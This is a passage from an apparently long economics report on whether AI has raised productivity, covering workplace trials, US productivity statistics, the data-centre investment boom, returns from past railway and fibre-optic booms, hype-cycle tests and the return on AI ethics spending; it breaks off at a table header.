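A 1.5 percent gain can still be worth paying for. If an hour of work is worth $50 to the firm, the extra 60 hours are worth $3,000 a week, while 50 subscriptions at $30 a month cost about $350 a week. Training and checking would add to the cost. The firm could profit from AI even if its managers never noticed the gain in productivity, since sales can easily change by more than 1.5 percent for other reasons.

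These inputs are illustrative, but we get a similar result from Bick, Blandin and Deming's finding that American workers used generative AI for about 6 percent of their working hours. If AI cut the time needed for those tasks by 30 percent, the same tasks would have taken about 8.6 percent of working hours without it (6 ÷ 0.7). AI then saves 2.6 percent of working hours, and if workers turn half of that saving into output, output rises by 1.3 percent.

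### Where the rest of the gain goes

In the example, most of the loss occurs because AI helps with only a fifth of the work. This is the main point of economists who expect small gains, and the evidence on how intensively people use AI supports it for now. But the share of work AI helps with could grow a great deal as people find more uses for it.

The 30 percent figure may also be too high for everyday work. Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that trials typically use narrow, well-defined tasks and prompt people to use AI, often after training them. Workers on their own may choose the wrong tasks or use the tools badly. METR's first trial shows that they can also misjudge the benefit, so surveys of time saved probably overstate it.

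AI also creates new work. In Denmark, 8 percent of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on new tasks because of it, and the share was about twice as high where employers did promote it. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, which fits Frey's idea of a verification tax. Another 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

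It is harder to judge how productively people use the time they save. About 85 percent of Danish users said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks, but the other tasks may be worth less than the ones AI sped up. A firm also can't easily cut costs when 50 people each save 2.4 hours a week. The total equals three full-time jobs, but the firm can do without three people only if it redistributes everyone's work.

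The view that gains come late is most convincing here. Firms may need to redesign jobs before scattered time savings lower costs or raise sales, and some of the new integration work in Denmark may be a step towards that. But Danish employers that combined encouragement, company chatbots and training saw no change in staffing or pay after two years. Gains from computers peaked after about seven years, so if AI follows a similar path, it is too early to expect much. That explanation will be harder to defend if these firms still show no change around 2030.

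Low use and saved time that doesn't turn into more output seem enough to explain most of the gap between the trials and the executives' answers. This explanation doesn't require the trials to be wrong or large gains to have gone unmeasured.

### Whether agents have changed the picture

Agents could increase several numbers in the calculation at once. If they saved 60 percent of the time on tasks that fill 40 percent of working hours, and the other assumptions stayed the same, output would rise by 6 percent instead of 1.5 percent. Most executives would notice a gain of that size. But less of the saved time could turn into output if employees have to spend more of it checking longer and more complicated work.

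Most of the evidence on firms is too old to settle whether gains on tasks reach the firm. The Danish payroll data end in December 2024, and Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey in January 2026, before the number of people using OpenAI's Codex agent grew fivefold in six months. The Census figures are current, but they measure adoption rather than intensity of use.

Agents have clearly changed the way many programmers work, and AI companies' own records suggest that agents have sped up the companies' research. There is no comparable evidence yet that agents have affected productivity at ordinary firms. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so later rounds should be among the first to detect any effect.

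## Has AI moved national productivity statistics?

American output per hour has grown faster since generative AI appeared, but national statistics do not show that AI is the main reason. Growth had already picked up before ChatGPT launched, and it varies so much from year to year that a modest gain from AI could go undetected for decades.

### The latest figures

US labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the preliminary estimate of 5 November on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. Growth from a year earlier was a more typical 2.1 percent, according to the agency's online bulletin, *The Economics Daily*. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* puts average productivity growth in the business sector at 2.5 percent a year between early 2023 and mid-2026. That is one percentage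 point above the 2005–2022 average but below the 3.3 percent of 1996–2004.

TFP growth has been less impressive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly TFP series and a version adjusted for utilisation, meaning how hard people and equipment are working. A restaurant that fills every table with the same cooks and ovens produces more per hour without any new technology, and the adjustment is meant to remove such gains. The August 2026 update showed TFP growing 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, while the adjusted measure fell 0.4 percent.

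Averaging the quarterly figures gives this breakdown of labour productivity growth:

| Source of growth, year to mid-2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| Harder use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Remaining TFP growth | −0.4 |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **2.0** |

Taken literally, the effort-adjusted series implies that Americans produced more per hour because they had more equipment and worked harder, and that any efficiency gain from AI was too small to outweigh whatever was lowering efficiency. But the quarterly figures probably contain a lot of error, since economists have to infer effort. The adjusted series fell at an annual rate of more than 2 percent in both of the first two quarters of 2026, and it is hard to believe that American technology deteriorated that quickly. The figures also end before the strong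 third quarter.

Labour productivity also grew faster than TFP early in the 1990s boom. Fortune (2026) quotes San Francisco Fed researchers as saying that the start of a high-growth period is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight".

Output per hour in the euro area rose by only about 1 percent in total between late 2019 and mid-2024, against 6 or 7 percent in the United States. European firms can buy the same chatbots, and executives in Britain and Germany report using AI only somewhat less than American ones do. Such a small difference in adoption seems unlikely to have caused such a large difference in growth. But the 2022 jump in energy prices hurt Europe more, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much AI contributed in either place.

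### Building data centres and using AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away if domestic firms supply the labour and materials, whereas using AI adds to GDP only when people produce more with it. The two effects are easy to confuse when both are growing. But construction also takes up working hours, so it may raise GDP without changing output per hour.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimates the effect of the data-centre building boom. He uses FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy, to compare what happened with what would have happened without the boom. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, it was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend.

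Furman assumes that imports account for 75 percent of the extra spending, or about 1 percent of GDP. Imported equipment does not raise GDP, because when a company imports a $100,000 server, investment rises and net exports fall by that amount. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for American suppliers, and in his model, the total effect on GDP is roughly the same. Furman finds that the stock market boom matters more, because households that feel richer spend more. With both booms included, his estimate for GDP doubles to about 0.6 percent, and the fall in unemployment grows from about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

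Furman's numbers suggest that data-centre spending explains little of the productivity pickup, although critics of the more optimistic claims about AI often say it explains the strong economy. If the spending has raised GDP by 0.6 percent and employment by about 0.3 percent, it has raised output per worker by at most 0.3 percent, mainly because busy firms get more output from their existing staff. Spread over the roughly two years since the boom began, that is about 0.15 percentage points a year. Furman stresses that he used a single model and that the import share could be even higher than he assumed.

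Once finished, data centres can raise labour productivity, because even imported servers add to the capital available to workers. In the first official figures, however, extra capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2025, down from 1.1 points in 2024. The 2025 estimate is preliminary and divides capital into six broad asset types instead of the usual 90, which puts servers in the same category as lorries. The detailed calculation gives servers more weight, because they become obsolete faster and so must generate more income each year per dollar spent. Later revisions may therefore attribute more of the growth in 2025 to capital and less to TFP.

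### Brynjolfsson and the Federal Reserve economists

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the productivity gains from AI had finally become visible. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan 2026) quotes the central passage. The government had just revised payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Fewer workers producing the same output means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its earlier average of 1.4 percent. He also thought that the United States was leaving the early phase of restructuring and training and entering the rising part of the productivity J-curve.

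Later data were less favourable. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports official productivity growth of 2.1 percent for 2025 as a whole, or 2.5 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent in the fourth quarter. GDP covers more than business output, but a gap as wide as that between 1.5 percent and the 3.7 percent figure for GDP would be unusual. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is still 50 percent above the old average, though well short of double.

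The jobs revision was also weak evidence that AI had raised productivity. American employers have roughly 159 million people on their payrolls, so removing 403,000 from the count raises output per worker by about a quarter of 1 percent. The effect would be the same whether AI, high interest rates or a shortage of applicants explained the missing jobs. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics explains the more recent figures without reference to AI. He says the labour force is growing slowly and hiring has been weak, so growth in total hours has slowed while output has stayed strong.

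Another problem with the J-curve argument is that measured TFP growth should exceed true TFP growth in the rising phase, but measured growth fell by almost half in 2025. Firms were also still adopting AI quickly in 2026, and many had barely begun to change how they work. That looks more like the phase in which uncounted investment is growing and official figures understate progress. Even if Brynjolfsson is right about AI's benefits, he could be wrong about when they reach the statistics.

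Other economists saw no effect. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", according to Fortune (2026). He also found no sign of it in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms, and said that a J-curve might or might not explain this.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve completed most of their analysis in June 2026. They conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They still expect AI's eventual effects to be large and persistent.

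The timing mostly supports them. Labour productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. CME Group lists annual growth of 2.0 percent for 2023, 3.0 percent for 2024 and 2.2 percent for 2025, an average of 2.4 percent. The three years before that must therefore have averaged about 2.0 percent:

(6 × 2.2 − 3 × 2.4) / 3 = 2.0

ChatGPT appeared only at the end of those years, so about 0.5 percentage points of the 0.9-point increase, from 1.5% to 2.4%, came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The remaining 0.4 points are an upper limit on AI's contribution only if nothing else was slowing growth after 2022. The split is also rough because employers laid off many less-skilled workers in 2020 and rehired them as the economy reopened, which distorted output per hour in both directions.

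Furman takes a position between the two. In November he wrote that he saw signs of higher productivity from AI if he squinted, but called them "debatable and not large". In July he had told the Chinese business news service Yicai that AI had perhaps added a cumulative 0.5 percentage points to growth since 2019. Output per hour rose by about 14 percent in that time, so by his estimate AI accounted for about 4 percent of the increase. His estimate is close to the TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026 that Korinek and colleagues calculated from people's use of AI.

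Furman also explained how such a small total could include large gains at some firms. Most firms, he said, had not really used AI, and some had become less productive because they hired people to work out what to do with it. Perhaps 10 percent had learned to use it well. If those firms produce a tenth of the economy's output and have become 5 percent more productive, they add 0.5 percent to the total, before subtracting the losses of the firms still experimenting. He expects labour productivity growth to settle at around 2.5 percent a year, far below the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley predict.

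Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Yicai that TFP did not drive the growth in 2024 and 2025, and that he calculated negative TFP growth for 2026. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series is consistent with his result for the first half of 2026. His claim about 2024 is harder to accept, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes half of that year's 3.0 percent growth to TFP.

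The Federal Reserve economists' interpretation best fits the evidence up to 2025. But a contribution from AI of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year would be consistent with their conclusion, Furman's estimate and most of the data.

### Growth by industry

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have grown most in industries that use it heavily. The investment bank Morgan Stanley reported on 6 November 2026 that it had. According to the Chinese finance website 中金在线 (CNFOL, 2026), the bank found that 12 industries with high exposure to AI accounted for about 83 percent of American productivity growth, while growth in the other 52 was weak or negative. The news site Sina rounded the share up to "nearly 90 percent".

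The bank measured output per employee, which also rises when employees work longer hours or get more equipment, so the finding is weaker evidence for AI than it sounds. Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), in *海外研选日报1109*, its daily digest of bank research, says the gains came mainly from rising output and capital deepening. An industry supplying the data-centre boom could show this pattern before AI made any of its customers more efficient. Cailian also reports early signs of AI replacing workers in some areas, which would fit better with productivity gains from using AI.

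The 83 percent is also a share of net growth, which can exaggerate concentration. Suppose national growth is 2 percent and the 12 industries contribute 1.66 points. The other 52 contribute a net 0.34 points, but some of them could be adding 0.84 points while others subtract 0.5. The successful industries outside the top 12 would then matter more than the 83 percent figure suggests.

Exposure also describes what AI could do in an industry, but doesn't directly measure how much people there use it. Highly exposed industries such as software and finance also adopted earlier digital technology readily. A better test would be whether growth has increased more in exposed industries than in others, compared with each industry's growth before 2022.

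Official counts show a more mixed pattern in 2025.

| Group of industries | Industries with rising labour productivity |
|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 35 of 46 |
| Selected services | 15 of 30 |
| Manufacturing and mining | 41 of 85 |

Trade did best, with output per hour up 4.4 percent in wholesaling and 2.9 percent in retailing. In 2024, retailing and the group that includes farming and forestry led the 21 major industries in TFP growth. AI adoption by American firms is highest in other industries, and farm output depends heavily on the weather. Manufacturing remains weak, and Fleming calculates in *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* that its productivity in early 2026 was still 3 percent below its 2011 peak.

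These counts weight small and large industries equally, so they don't contradict Morgan Stanley's result. But they show that some of the best recent performances came from outside the industries most associated with AI.

### Why a gain could take 27 years to detect

Annual productivity growth varies with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 percentage points over long periods. That makes a small, lasting improvement hard to distinguish from a run of good years. The average of several years is more reliable than a single year, and its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. Economists usually want a change to exceed two standard errors, which luck alone would produce only about one time in twenty. The wait is therefore:

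years needed = (2 × standard deviation / gain)²

For a gain of 0.5 points a year, this is (2 × 1.3 / 0.5)², or about 27 years.

The wait depends heavily on the standard deviation of annual growth. This is only 0.53 points for the three years 2023–2025, but about 0.95 points when estimated from the San Francisco Fed's labour productivity figures for the four quarters to mid-2026, assuming each quarter is independent of the last. The table gives the wait in years for both values.

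| Standard deviation | Gain of 0.1 points | Gain of 0.3 points | Gain of 0.5 points | Gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (annual figures, 2023–2025) | 112 | 12 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 (quarterly figures to mid-2026) | 364 | 40 | 15 | 3.6 |
| 1.3 (long periods) | 676 | 75 | 27 | 7 |

The first two rows use three and four observations from years without a recession, so they are almost certainly too optimistic. The last row is the safest guide. A gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, the range Acemoglu's formula gives with newer inputs, would take from most of a lifetime to several centuries to become detectable.

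Even 27 years is too short, because the formula requires knowing exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If economists estimate that rate from average growth in the 15 years before generative AI, the standard error of that average alone is 1.3/√15, or 0.34 points. Two standard errors come to 0.67 points, so a gain of 0.5 points would not pass the test however long they waited.

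Productivity growth in 2023–2025 was 0.9 percentage points above the average for 2007–2019, but the standard error of a three-year average is about 0.75 points. A pickup of this size could easily be due to chance, and even a statistically clear one would not show that AI caused it.

Data revisions also make it harder to detect any effect of AI. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left its output estimates unchanged. This routine correction raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, an increase as large as many economists expect from AI.

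### Evidence that could arrive sooner

Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, accepts that central banks can't wait for certainty. In *The AI Moment* (2026), she says they need to look for early indicators, both in the data and in what businesses are doing. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, covers public data for tracking AI's impact.

Comparisons between industries could give an answer much sooner than national averages. A recession or a change in interest rates affects many industries at once, so some of its effect cancels out when researchers compare heavy users of AI with light users. Suppose growth in a typical industry varies by 4 points from year to year, and the comparison covers 32 heavy users and 32 light ones. The difference between the groups has a standard error of 4 × √(2/32), or 1 point, in a single year. If AI adds 0.5 points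 to national growth, and all of it comes from heavy users that make up half the economy, the gap between the groups is also 1 point. That gap would reach two standard errors in four years, compared with 27 years using national averages.

Real industries would be harder to compare, since they differ in size and heavy users of AI may have been growing faster anyway. Researchers would need to compare each industry with its own past, and to separate companies that sell AI from those that use it. Rising TFP at insurers and accountancy firms would be better evidence than further gains at chip designers. The main obstacle is that the data arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish 2024 TFP for major industries until December 2025, and its detailed manufacturing figures for 2023 came out in June 2026.

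Company records could show AI's effect on productivity even sooner if statistical agencies linked firms' answers about AI to their sales and hours worked, and recorded how much of the work AI does. The plant-level studies of machine learning show that this is possible, and that researchers need to follow firms for several years and include those that close.

A fall in data-centre spending would also help separate the efficiency gains from using AI from the effects of the building boom. In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, GDP growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Efficiency gains from using AI should largely survive such a fall. If TFP growth held up in industries that use AI while construction shrank and firms became less busy, it would be hard to attribute the gains to the boom.

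## What earlier technology booms returned to investors and users

The companies paying for the data-centre boom could lose money even if AI eventually adds a lot to productivity. Economists distinguish an investment's private return, which the investor earns, from its social return, which is the gain to society as a whole. The social return was far higher than the private return in the booms that built Britain's railways and the internet's cables.

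### How competition moves gains to users

Suppose travellers between two towns pay £200,000 a year for coaches, whose owners break even. A company builds a railway for £1 million and charges slightly less than the coaches. A rival then builds a second line, and competition drives fares down. For simplicity, people make the same journeys throughout.

| | One railway | Two rival railways |
|---|---|---|
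| Cost of construction | £1,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Fares per year | £180,000 | £100,000 |
| Running costs per year | £50,000 | £60,000 |
| Profit per year | £130,000 | £40,000 |
| Passengers' saving per year | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Private return | 13% | 2% |
| Social return | 15% | 7% |

Railway companies can't get their money back by closing, because a used railway cutting is worth very little. They therefore keep running trains as long as fares cover operating costs, even if investors never recover the cost of construction.

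The second line saved passengers money, but it cost £1 million and reduced the combined gain from £150,000 to £140,000 a year. The passengers' extra savings came out of the first company's profits. Low prices after a boom are therefore weak evidence that the boom was good for society. The case is stronger if low fares lead people to make journeys they would not otherwise make.

### British railways in the 1840s

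The promoters of an estimated 1,263 new British railways tried to meet Parliament's November 1845 deadline for proposals. Railway construction reached 6.7 percent of GDP in 1847, compared with about 2.5 percent for American data centres and their equipment in 2026. The table comes from *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015), which used timetables to identify the stretches of line that faced competition.

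| | 1843 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations | 353 | 1,480 |
| Stretches of line with no alternative rail route | 67% | 29% |
| Established companies' profit per mile | £1,811 | £1,231 |
| Dividends as a share of capital invested | 4.7% | 2.7% |

By April 1850, British railway shares had fallen 66 percent from their peak. Dividends rose to 7.0 percent in 1847, then collapsed and did not come near that level in the next two decades. British government bonds paid about 3 percent in 1850 with much less risk. The lines added during the boom did worst. The York and North Midland, for example, earned 10.1 percent in 1850 on its original network but lost 0.3 percent on its new lines.

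Demand for rail travel grew quickly throughout. Passenger numbers rose by 180 percent and receipts from passengers by 109 percent, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Part of this drop may have come from more people travelling in the cheaper carriages, but fares also fell in every class.

Campbell and Turner argue that managers were not foolish to expand. Each had a reason to build, because a company that refused would have lost traffic to its rivals, but all of them might have been better off building less. Investors had less excuse. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that reliable figures available at the time showed demand would be too low to justify their hopes.

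The benefit to users is harder to measure. The economic historian Tim Leunig estimated that by 1912 the railways were saving passengers time and money worth about 14 percent of national income. That is probably an upper limit, because the method values journeys that people would not have made by coach. The estimate also covers lines built before and long after the 1840s. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) quotes the historian William Quinn as saying that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems.

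Britain's railway booms had different outcomes. Odlyzko told Harford that the smaller boom of the 1830s eventually rewarded investors who held on, but that the 1860s boom was a disaster for investors and may not have benefited society enough to make up for their losses.

### Fibre-optic cable in the 1990s

Telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s based on forecasts that greatly overestimated the growth of internet traffic. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, said traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. At the rate they claimed, traffic would have grown almost 2,000-fold in three years, rather than about eightfold.

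Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, went bankrupt in January 2002, listing assets of about $22 billion. Its shareholders lost their entire investment. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million, valuing the whole at about $400 million. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud. Its shareholders also lost their entire investment, and most bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. These are two of the worst cases, and investors in companies that survived did better.

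The telecom boom put a lot of fibre in the ground and under the sea, even though investors didn't always get paid (Fortune, 2021). The cables still worked, and new owners who had bought networks for a small fraction of their cost could charge low prices and make a profit. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from 3 percent in 2000 to almost half in 2007.

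Cheap long-distance capacity helped make online video possible, but households also needed local connections and videos to watch. The surplus fibre can therefore account for only part of the internet's value to users.

### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how the gains from innovation are usually divided. Schumpeterian profits, named after Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits that firms earn from innovation. The alchemist fallacy is expecting to get rich by turning lead into gold, when gold would become cheap as soon as everyone learned the trick.

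Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American business after 1948. If a firm's costs fall by $100 and it cuts its prices by $93, it keeps 7 percent of the saving, which is about what he found for the initial share. Competitors then copy the innovation, and he judged that this erodes the extra profit by about 20 percent a year. Society's gain lasts much longer. If r is the rate at which future gains are discounted, then:

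share kept = initial share × r / (r + rate of erosion)

At a discount rate of 9 percent, innovators keep 0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2 percent, of the gains. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's work, gives this as his estimate for the whole postwar period. Harford puts the share at 3.7 percent for 1948–2001. On either estimate, customers and other firms receive more than 95 percent of the gains.

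A firm could keep only 2 percent of the gains from its innovations and still be a good investment, because Nordhaus was measuring profits beyond a normal return on capital. Investors overpay when share prices assume that companies will keep much more than that. In Nordhaus's example, faster productivity growth in the "new economy" of the late 1990s would have justified a $6 trillion rise in share values if companies had kept 90 percent of the benefit. Share values did rise by about that much between 1995 and 2000. If companies had kept 2.2 percent, the same gains would have justified a rise of only about $150 billion.

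The estimate is an average across the economy, and some companies keep far more. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites Google and Facebook, which found ways to make money from advertising after the dot-com crash, and the soaring profits of Nvidia, which designs AI chips. A few AI companies may do equally well, but many investors are paying for that possibility, and some of them will have chosen other companies.

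### AI spending, borrowing and revenue

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion, and the rest includes warehouses. But the total leaves out every other company building data centres.

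The four companies have long paid for their investment out of profits, but that is getting harder. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

The largest technology companies are borrowing more to finance AI. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Financing is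 circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

Borrowing matters because it determines who bears the losses. Odlyzko found that individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, provided almost all the money for the railways of the 1840s. Quinn finds it reassuring that a bubble's collapse does limited damage when banks have stayed out of it. The Bank of England's warning suggests there is less reason for such reassurance with AI, though the Bank also found that Britain's financial system had been resilient so far.

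AI revenue is growing very fast. Anthropic's was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). But the company has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is a third more than its current revenue. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic's losses were still growing in the third quarter.

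Such growth shows that customers want the product, but not that investors will earn a good return. Railway passenger receipts doubled while railway shares lost two-thirds of their value. Adding up AI companies' revenues can also mislead, because Anthropic pays much of its revenue to cloud providers, which count it again as their own.

### What $500 billion of equipment must earn

Suppose companies buy $500 billion of AI equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless, and their investors require 10 percent a year. If C is the cost, r the required return and n the lifetime in years, the equipment breaks even when:

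annual earnings = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives about $132 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. In the first year, $50 billion of that goes to investors as their return and $82 billion repays part of the original cost. If running costs took 40 percent of revenue, customers would have to pay about $220 billion a year.

| Useful life | Earnings needed per year | Example |
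|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $201 billion | Chips that quickly become obsolete |
| 5 years | $132 billion | The case above |
| 6 years | $115 billion | Alphabet's accounting life for servers |
| 20 years | $59 billion | A data-centre building |
| 40 years | $51 billion | The longest-lived data-centre assets |

How long chips stay profitable is therefore one of the most important unknowns. Newer chips can make an older one too expensive to use years before it stops working, and rapidly falling prices for AI output make this more likely. But if demand continues to exceed supply, old chips could stay profitable for longer than their owners assumed.

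Companies also buy new equipment every year. If they spent $500 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they would soon have five years' worth of purchases in use at once, and that equipment would have to earn about $660 billion a year.

Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply that AI had raised American productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, which is worth roughly $85 billion to $135 billion a year. Even if AI companies could charge for that entire gain, only the top of the range would cover the $132 billion that a single $500 billion purchase has to earn. Their income could be higher, because they also sell to households and to customers abroad. A 2 percent gain would be worth about $670 billion a year, and AI companies would need only a fifth of it to cover the same purchase.

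The timing of the gains matters more for chips than it did for railways. If the five-year equipment earned nothing for its first two years, it would have to earn $243 billion in each of the other three, 84 percent more than without the delay. For an asset that lasts 40 years, the same delay would raise the required annual earnings by only 22 percent. If AI's gains take about seven years to peak, as those from computers did, companies will have scrapped most of the chips they bought in 2026 before their customers get the full benefit. Late gains could therefore still help the economy, but they may come too late for the people financing today's equipment.

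### The technologies people forget

Defenders of the AI boom often compare it with railways or electricity, which are famous because they succeeded. Suppose investors heavily promoted 20 technologies and five succeeded. If histories cover all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, a reader would find a success rate of 63 percent (five out of eight) when the true rate was 25 percent.

The railway booms also had failures. Harford mentions promoters in the 1830s who backed trains driven by sails and by rockets. In 1847 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel opened an "atmospheric" railway in Devon, on which air pressure in a pipe between the rails pushed the trains. The leather seal on the pipe leaked and decayed, and the company abandoned the system after less than a year.

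Other technologies worked but found few buyers. By 1967 airlines had taken out options on more than 70 supersonic Concorde airliners, but only 14 entered service, with the national airlines of Britain and France. Dean Kamen, who invented the Segway scooter, expected to sell 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. The company had made about 140,000 when it stopped production in 2020, equal to 14 weeks of sales at the rate he forecast.

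A technology's success can also be temporary. EconoFact notes that railways made many canals redundant within decades, and suggests that a better technology could do the same to today's language models.

These examples don't show that AI will fail, and choosing only failures would be as misleading as choosing only successes. AI already has far more users than the Segway ever did. A fairer method is to list technologies that people were excited about at the time and find out what happened to all of them.

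### Tests of the hype cycle

Since 1995, the research firm Gartner has published lists that place technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau as the technology becomes useful. The curve is popular partly because it makes disappointment look like a normal stage on the way to success.

Most technologies do not follow Gartner's hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's lists from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved through the stages roughly as predicted. More than 50 appeared on the lists in only one year. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Some spread without a slump, and six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover.

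Academic studies have also found problems with Gartner's hype cycle model. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert checked it against Gartner's records in 2016 and found inconsistencies. Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013 and found that their peaks and slumps in expectations differed considerably in shape.

These tests are imperfect, because Gartner renames and drops technologies, and one that disappears from a list may have become too ordinary to mention. Gartner also places technologies on the curve by judgement, so its placements are hard to prove wrong. But the results are good enough to reject the idea that a slump is a sign of coming success. If *The Economist*'s estimate is right, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover.

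Whether AI fits the curve depends on what counts as one technology. AI as a field has recovered from two winters, but expert systems never regained their former prominence. The recovery also did little for the people who had paid for the earlier wave. For example, an investor who bought shares in the Lisp machine maker Symbolics in the 1980s gained nothing from ChatGPT's success.

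## Does spending on AI ethics pay?

Organisations spend money on AI ethics to prevent harm from their AI, for example through audits, bias testing, privacy protection, training and oversight boards. This can save a company from fines, lawsuits and expensive mistakes, but much of the benefit may go to other people, and researchers have measured little of the benefit overall. One published example shows a return of 385 percent, but it assumes the company would otherwise certainly have paid a $6 million fine.

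### The Holistic Return on Ethics framework

*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023), by Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, presents a Holistic Return on Ethics framework that adds up three kinds of return. Three of the paper's five authors worked at IBM, which sells software for governing AI. Economic returns include extra sales, lower costs and cheaper capital. A company might win new customers by correcting a system trained on biased data. Reputational returns come from the trust of customers, staff and investors, which may bring in money later. The third kind of return is capabilities, such as skills and software, which the framework values as real options.

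A real option is a small investment that buys the choice to do more later. Suppose a company can spend $0.3 million now on learning to audit its AI. Next year it could spend another $1 million to launch a product for hospitals that is equally likely to earn $2 million or $0.5 million. If the company had to commit to everything now, it would spend $1.3 million to earn an average of $1.25 million, for an expected loss of $0.05 million. If it can wait until it knows how much hospitals will pay, it will launch only if the product would earn $2 million, so its expected gain is 0.5 × (2 − 1) − 0.3, or $0.2 million.

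In simplified notation, the framework's equation is:

ROI = [Σ α^(j − t) × (E + R + C) − (I + I_c)] / (I + I_c)

ROI is the return on investment. E, R and C are the economic, reputational and capability returns in year j, and Σ means adding up the returns over all the years. I is the main investment, made in year t, and I_c is the extra spending on capabilities. The factor α, which equals one minus the firm's cost of capital, makes later returns count for less. If the cost of capital is 10 percent, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

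Bevilacqua and colleagues apply this to an imaginary company with revenue of $100 million. It spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks and so avoids a $6 million fine in the second year. Good publicity that year is worth another $0.5 million. The managers then notice that, for an extra $0.3 million now, the platform could also save $0.5 million on software testing.

| Returns included | Investment | Discounted returns | Net gain | ROI |
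|---|---|---|---|---|
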